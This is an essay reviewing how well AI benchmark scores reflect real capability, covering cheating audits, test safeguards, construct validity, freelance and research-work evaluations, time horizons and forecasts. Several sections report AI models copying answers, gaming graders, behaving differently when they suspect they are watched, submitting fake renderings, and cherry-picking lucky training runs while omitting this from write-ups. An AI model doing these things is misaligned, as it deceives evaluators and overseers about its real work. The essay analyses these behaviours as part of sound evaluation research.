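To measure how much such cheating adds to benchmark scores, Cursor removed the project history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the tests again, Naman Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*.

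| Benchmark | Model | Normal access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

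On the multilingual benchmark, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points with normal access but by only 6 with restricted access, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappeared. Composer 2.5 also fell from slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 to behind it. The restrictions may have blocked some honest uses of the web, such as reading documentation, so cheating may not explain the whole drop.

A model that copies an answer may still be able to solve the task. Cursor's auditing program classified 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro as retrieved fixes. Those successes were worth about 55 points, but the score fell by only 14 points when the model had to work without looking up answers, so it could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of these tasks on its own. Similarly, when Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, a frontier model still solved 237 (68%) of the 351 tasks on which it had copied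 solutions. The share of copied answers is therefore a poor measure of how much copying inflates a score, and evaluators have to rerun the test without access to the answers to measure the inflation.

Cheating became more common as models improved, then dropped. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They counted a pass as a violation only if the transcript showed how the model cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating affected the grade or was meant to.

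| Model | Passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks with a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

The models didn't all have the same access to the web or the project history, so the test conditions may explain some of the differences. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of these tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13. A model that cheats less can therefore score lower than its predecessor without being less capable.

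Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, worries more broadly that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The coding benchmarks show that models do learn this, but the low rates of it in Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that developers may be able to reduce at least the kinds of cheating they know about.

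### Practice and cheating

Training on tasks that resemble a benchmark's is legitimate, just as it is for students to prepare for an exam with past exams. Pan's team, for example, trained its model on bug fixes from projects that SWE-bench doesn't use. A model that improves this way has got better at fixing bugs, at least in that format.

Evaluators can tell these gains apart by changing the test conditions. A gain from practice should remain on new tasks of the same kind, with a sound grader and no access to the answers. A gain from memorized questions disappears on new questions, and a gain from looking up solutions disappears when the evaluator blocks access to them. The skill gained from practice is real, though it may be narrow and help little with other kinds of work.

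Some cases are hard to classify. On a graphics task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent found a program for a similar problem on its creator's website and used it as inspiration without copying it. Adams and colleagues point out that relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill, and it makes sense for a programmer at work to use a published fix. But a benchmark score should predict how a model handles bugs that nobody has fixed yet, and looking up fixes doesn't help with those.

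Evaluators can make the rules clearer. When Poolside added an instruction not to copy online solutions or use answers from elsewhere in the project, its model cheated less but didn't stop. With such an instruction in place, a developer can also penalize copying without arguing over whether the model should have known not to do it.

### What each safeguard misses

Private test sets keep questions and answers off the web, so they are much less likely to appear in pretraining data, but a developer can still train on similar tasks. If an evaluator tests a model on its developer's servers, the developer receives the questions. Secrecy also makes faulty graders harder to find, because outsiders can't inspect the tasks. OpenAI could audit both SWE-bench sets because they were public.

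New questions guard against leaks without having to be kept secret, but only until the next models train on them. A new question may also closely resemble an old one. If a model does worse on this year's contest than on last year's, it may have memorized last year's questions, or this year's may be harder. Comparing it with a model that shows no sign of memorization can help separate the two explanations. A generator like Wu's can keep producing new problems, but it tests only the kind of problem it generates. Grading may also be less reliable on new questions, since fewer people have had time to find mistakes in the answer key.

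Audits of transcripts can show that a model looked up an answer, but not that it remembered one unless the model mentions it. OpenAI could tell that GPT-5.2 knew about a later software version only because its reasoning referred to it. Adams and colleagues say that model judges catch only the kinds of cheating developers already know about, so people still need to read samples. Even people can find the judgements difficult. Two members of Luo's team independently labelled 39 passing attempts and disagreed on five of them about whether the model had earned the pass.

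Restricting the test environment prevents some cheating instead of detecting it afterwards. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a setup with no network access and no project history from after the bug report. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, an agent can reach only the server that runs the model. Before this restriction, 32 of Claude Opus 5's 642 attempts had contacted websites that host code. The evaluator also grades the agent's changes in a clean copy of the project, so most tampering with the agent's own copy has no effect. However, Luo and colleagues describe a repair that stopped the recorded method of cheating but left the protected information available by another route. They recommend running new attempts after every repair and auditing those too.

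None of these safeguards deals fully with models that recognize a test. Jain warns that such models may change their behaviour in ways that restricting internet access can't fix. If a model cheats less when it suspects it is being watched, its transcripts will show little sign of cheating, but its score may still not reflect how it behaves in ordinary use.

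## How benchmark scores compare with performance on real work

A score that passes these checks shows how well a model does on the tasks in the benchmark. Developers, investors and forecasters usually want to know more than that, such as whether the model could do a programmer's job. Inferring this from the score takes several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it needs beyond the claim above it |
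|---|---|
| The model beat the human score | A lead larger than the margin of error |
| The model is better than people at these tasks | A suitable comparison group, matching conditions, a sound grader, and no leaked or looked-up answers |
| The model is better at the ability these tasks sample | Tasks that cover the whole ability, and a score that depends on that ability more than on anything else |
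| The model can do the job | Abilities that cover the whole job, and results that are good enough nearly every time |
| The model is generally capable | Similar results in many different jobs, including some that developers didn't train for |

On GPQA Diamond, o1's lead over OpenAI's experts was small enough to be due to chance, and all of it came from physics. Even a clear lead in physics would only have shown that o1 was better at answering multiple-choice physics questions, which are a small part of a physicist's work.

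Someone who gives each of the five claims a 90% chance, provided the one above it holds, should give all five together only a 59% chance. But an employer who can test a model on the job itself doesn't need the first three claims, which makes trials on real work valuable.

### Whether a test measures the ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply it to language model benchmarks and distinguish several parts:

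- Face validity means that the test looks like a plausible test of the ability.
- Content validity means that its tasks represent all the important aspects of the ability.
- Convergent validity means that its scores rise and fall with those of other tests of the same ability.
- Discriminant validity means that its scores follow tests of other abilities less closely.
- Criterion validity, in its usual sense, means that its scores predict a result outside the test, such as performance at work.

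SWE-bench Verified has good face validity because its tasks are real bug reports. It has poor content validity as a test of software engineering because engineers also design systems, review code and work out what users want. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the passing fixes, which is evidence against the benchmark's criterion validity.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a latent factor model to express convergent and discriminant validity. In its simplest form, a model's standardized score on benchmark $j$ is

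$$x_j = \lambda_j f + e_j,$$

where $f$ is the hidden ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the benchmark reflects it, and $e_j$ is everything else that affects the score. If the errors are unrelated, two benchmarks of the same ability have a correlation of $\lambda_j \lambda_k$. For benchmarks of two different abilities, that product shrinks by a factor $\varphi$, the correlation between the abilities themselves.

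Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If benchmarks in every category reflect the underlying abilities equally well, $\varphi$ is roughly $0.68/0.79 \approx 0.86$. Convergent validity is therefore good, but discriminant validity is weak. A high mathematics score is almost as much a sign of a recent, well-funded model as of mathematical ability.

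Tests designed for people also rely on the fact that people with advanced skills usually have basic ones too. An examiner doesn't check whether a law graduate can count the objects on a desk, because practically every law graduate can. Evaluators can't assume this of a model, so they have to test its basic skills separately.

### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the names, order or layout. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

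The strictest score is the chance of getting 16 answers right, four for each question in a family. If a model was right $c_j$ times out of six on question $j$, its score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

A single wrong answer among the 24 cuts this from 1 to 5/15, or a third.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
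| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the strict score, where some drop is inevitable because all 16 answers have to be right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, its strict score would have been about 70%. It scored much higher because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Users can find and work around such weak spots more easily than unpredictable failures. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes failed.

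Even on these questions, the best models beat people on a single try. Four people answered each family's original question, without a calculator or other tools, and were right 90.8% of the time. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of the four solved, which raises the human score. They also selected questions on which earlier models made mistakes, which lowers the models' scores. Nobody tested people on the repeats and variants. If people's errors were independent, they would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. The strict scores therefore show that models make mistakes, but not that they are less reliable than people.

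However, people did worst on mathematical and reasoning questions and best on visual ones, while models did the opposite. Across 19 kinds of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Misreading images caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. RL that mainly teaches a model to reason for longer may therefore not fix these errors.

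Small error rates matter more in long jobs. If a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a worker who gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of such jobs. At 99.9% per step, the worker finishes 95%. Real workers notice and fix many of their mistakes, and agents can too when something in the environment, such as a failed software test, reveals them.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures job performance directly by giving AI agents real commissions. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects by vetted freelancers on the website Upwork (新智元, *AI打工大排行*, 2026). The work includes 3D modelling, architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

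When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Those last two figures are a useful check on benchmark results. Opus 5.5 beat the best expert attempts on TasteVal, and Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its memory features, yet each would have failed to satisfy the client on nearly four projects out of five. But the best result has grown more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so an index based only on how hard the work was to automate last year would soon be out of date.

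Part of the growth came from better harnesses and bigger budgets. In the July tests, a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes until it passed or the budget ran out. The budget was up to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. The human standard is also high because it is the work the professional delivered. Another freelancer with the same brief might not have satisfied the client every time either.

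The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with AI. The AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but rated GPT-5.5 nearly three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. In one 3D project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake renderings, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model file and inspecting the geometry. A developer who used these judges as graders in RL would reward many projects that a client would reject, which helps explain why RL has improved performance on such work less than on mathematics.

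### A research organization's own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. The share of the work they could take over may be smaller, because an employee may have to go through the whole piece again if the missing marks are for checking facts.

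A later round tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard. The index can therefore identify the strongest models without showing whether they are good enough for a particular job.

Besides easy grading and training for the test, another reason benchmark scores exceed performance on real work, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye, is that many benchmarks compare new models with old ones rather than with people. Their own tasks also require a model to gather context that an employee would already have.

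### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR tries to put tests and real work on a common scale by measuring tasks in human working time. It times people on a set of tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The usual formula is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a task takes a person, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$, a quarter of the 50% horizon if $\beta$ is 1 and a sixteenth if $\beta$ is 0.5.

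By early 2026, the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved nearly all the tasks, so the estimate depended on a handful of very long ones, and for many of those METR had guessed the human time instead of measuring it.

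METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks give scores some room to rise again, but timing people on them is expensive. At TasteVal's wage of $119 an hour, one attempt at a 100-hour task costs $11,900, and a reliable estimate takes several attempts.

Performance on open-ended tasks is also hard to measure because people have to judge the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its researchers didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same article reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing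 evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models can be above the bar without producing useful evaluations if the bar is lower than what METR's staff would actually use. But a change in verbal grades is hard to turn into a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside study, found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable. If the times recorded for humans had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data are therefore better evidence that models are improving quickly than that a given model can do 12 hours of a programmer's work.

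Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like degrees of temperature. Without such units, "twice as capable" has no definite meaning, and a line on a chart may be straight because of the scale chosen.

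### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's researchers delegate real work to agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

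These rates are hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. As agents improve, people probably give them harder tasks, so the rise from 23% to 46% may understate the progress. People also tend not to delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail, so 46% may overstate the share of all research tasks that agents could do. Udinmwen (2026) writes in TechRadar that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development, even though some researchers use $23,000 of agent computing a day.

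Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. For matching models, an estimate based on METR's data is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's ratios put OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes, while the METR-based estimate is more than six hours.

The METR figure in this comparison is extrapolated from scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so conversion error may account for some of the difference. Naam also discusses the objection that some delegated tasks may be impossible, which would lower even a perfect agent's success rate. But uncertainty in the human times alone cannot explain a factor of 33. Much of OpenAI's daily work lacks the clear goals and automatic checks that METR's original tasks have.

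Judging by OpenAI's own numbers, a task's length seems to be only part of what makes it hard for an agent. If agents succeed 80% of the time at 12 minutes and 46% of the time at around three hours, $\beta$ is only about 0.6. Whether the task is monitoring a run or writing serving code may matter more than whether it takes another hour or two. 新智元 reports that programming tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, but that this link doesn't hold across the more varied projects in the Remote Labor Index.

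### Doing a whole research project

Researchers also have to come up with ideas, which Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline. The comparison was a recent paper by human researchers on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access.

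Sol achieved 35% of the paper's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Its method also slowed training, and at equal running times it achieved 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely. Someone who read only the write-ups would have thought both models had succeeded.

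Newer models did better but had an unfair advantage. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reproducing the published method, which it seems to have memorized from its training data. Its score still didn't match the paper's, so carrying out a good idea was also difficult.

The comparison rests on only one human paper, and it sets a demanding standard because researchers publish the ideas that worked. A typical idea from a good human researcher might also have achieved little after 3,000 GPU-hours. Still, the result shows that doing well on TasteVal, where models choose experiments to improve a given score, isn't enough for projects like these. On TasteVal, Fable 5.1 had already failed to check whether gains were real, and the same failure spoiled these projects.

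*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' reports.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that AI is nevertheless speeding up research a good deal. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. Outsiders can't check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and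 that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The speedup is consistent with InnovationEval's poor results. If people choose the questions and check the conclusions while agents write the code and monitor the runs, research can go much faster even though no agent could run a project alone. A company can therefore gain a great deal from a model even when the fourth claim in the table, that the model can do the job, is false.

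### From mathematics tests to the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, success on tests did lead to success in research. R1-Zero outscored the average AIME contestant in January 2025, and Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer. However, contest problems have known solutions and take hours, while research problems can take decades.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and released it on 20 November 2026, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann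 Hypothesis*. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a related family of functions.

Most of the objections to benchmark scores don't apply to this result. Claude can't have memorized the proof, because none existed. A plausible but faulty argument wouldn't have passed, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. The human baseline isn't in dispute either, since generations of the best mathematicians had tried and failed. A model working with a mathematician has proved a theorem that people couldn't prove on their own, which is the hardest part of a research mathematician's job.

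The proof shows what a model can do at its best. A theorem needs only one correct proof, so failed attempts don't matter if a checker can identify a correct one, whereas a freelancer's client needs their particular project to be right. Kelly and colleagues also mention models' failures at simple tasks, which are consistent with the proof because they show models at their worst.

Claude also had help from Alpöge, who guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. A mathematician's job includes choosing questions and explaining why an answer matters, and Lean can't check either of these.

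It is unclear how much RL contributed. Pretraining supplied the mathematical knowledge, and long reasoning, the harness and Alpöge's guidance all played some part. To isolate RL's contribution, Anthropic would have to give the pre-RL model the same problem, guidance and computing power. Mathematics suits RL well because a proof checker can verify the model's proofs, and the result can serve as the reward.

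The same feature limits what the proof implies about other fields. There is no equivalent of Lean for checking a lawyer's advice or a company's strategy, and it may take years to learn whether either was good. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of capability, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, and it warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. The best evidence of progress beyond those two fields comes from the freelance projects, where models have also improved quickly, but from a much lower level.

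### Two forecasts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published a week before the Riemann proof, Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

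This forecast rests partly on an inference from mathematics to AI research, which has a good deal in common with it. Many experiments produce a number that a program can check, and labs have strong reasons to automate the work. InnovationEval and OpenAI's 25% success rate on serving code show how far models still had to go in the autumn of 2026, but OpenAI's overall rate doubled in seven months, so a couple of years seems possible. Lifland and colleagues are bolder still and expect AI systems that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

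The other inference, from AI research to every field by 2030, is more speculative. It could hold even if skill in mathematics doesn't carry over to law or medicine, because automated researchers might invent better ways to train models for work that is hard to grade, though nobody has yet shown that they can.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. These forecasts come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, a week after the proof.

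The two forecasts are closer than their dates suggest, because they concern different events. AI could match the best experts in every field by 2030 and still take years to replace people in every job, since full automation also requires reliability and, in many jobs, robots. A 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years is also a serious possibility. The Remote Labor Index should provide some early evidence. If models complete nearly all of its projects by 2028, including the design and audio work that no program can grade, that would support Patel's view that the advance in mathematics was the start of a broader one.
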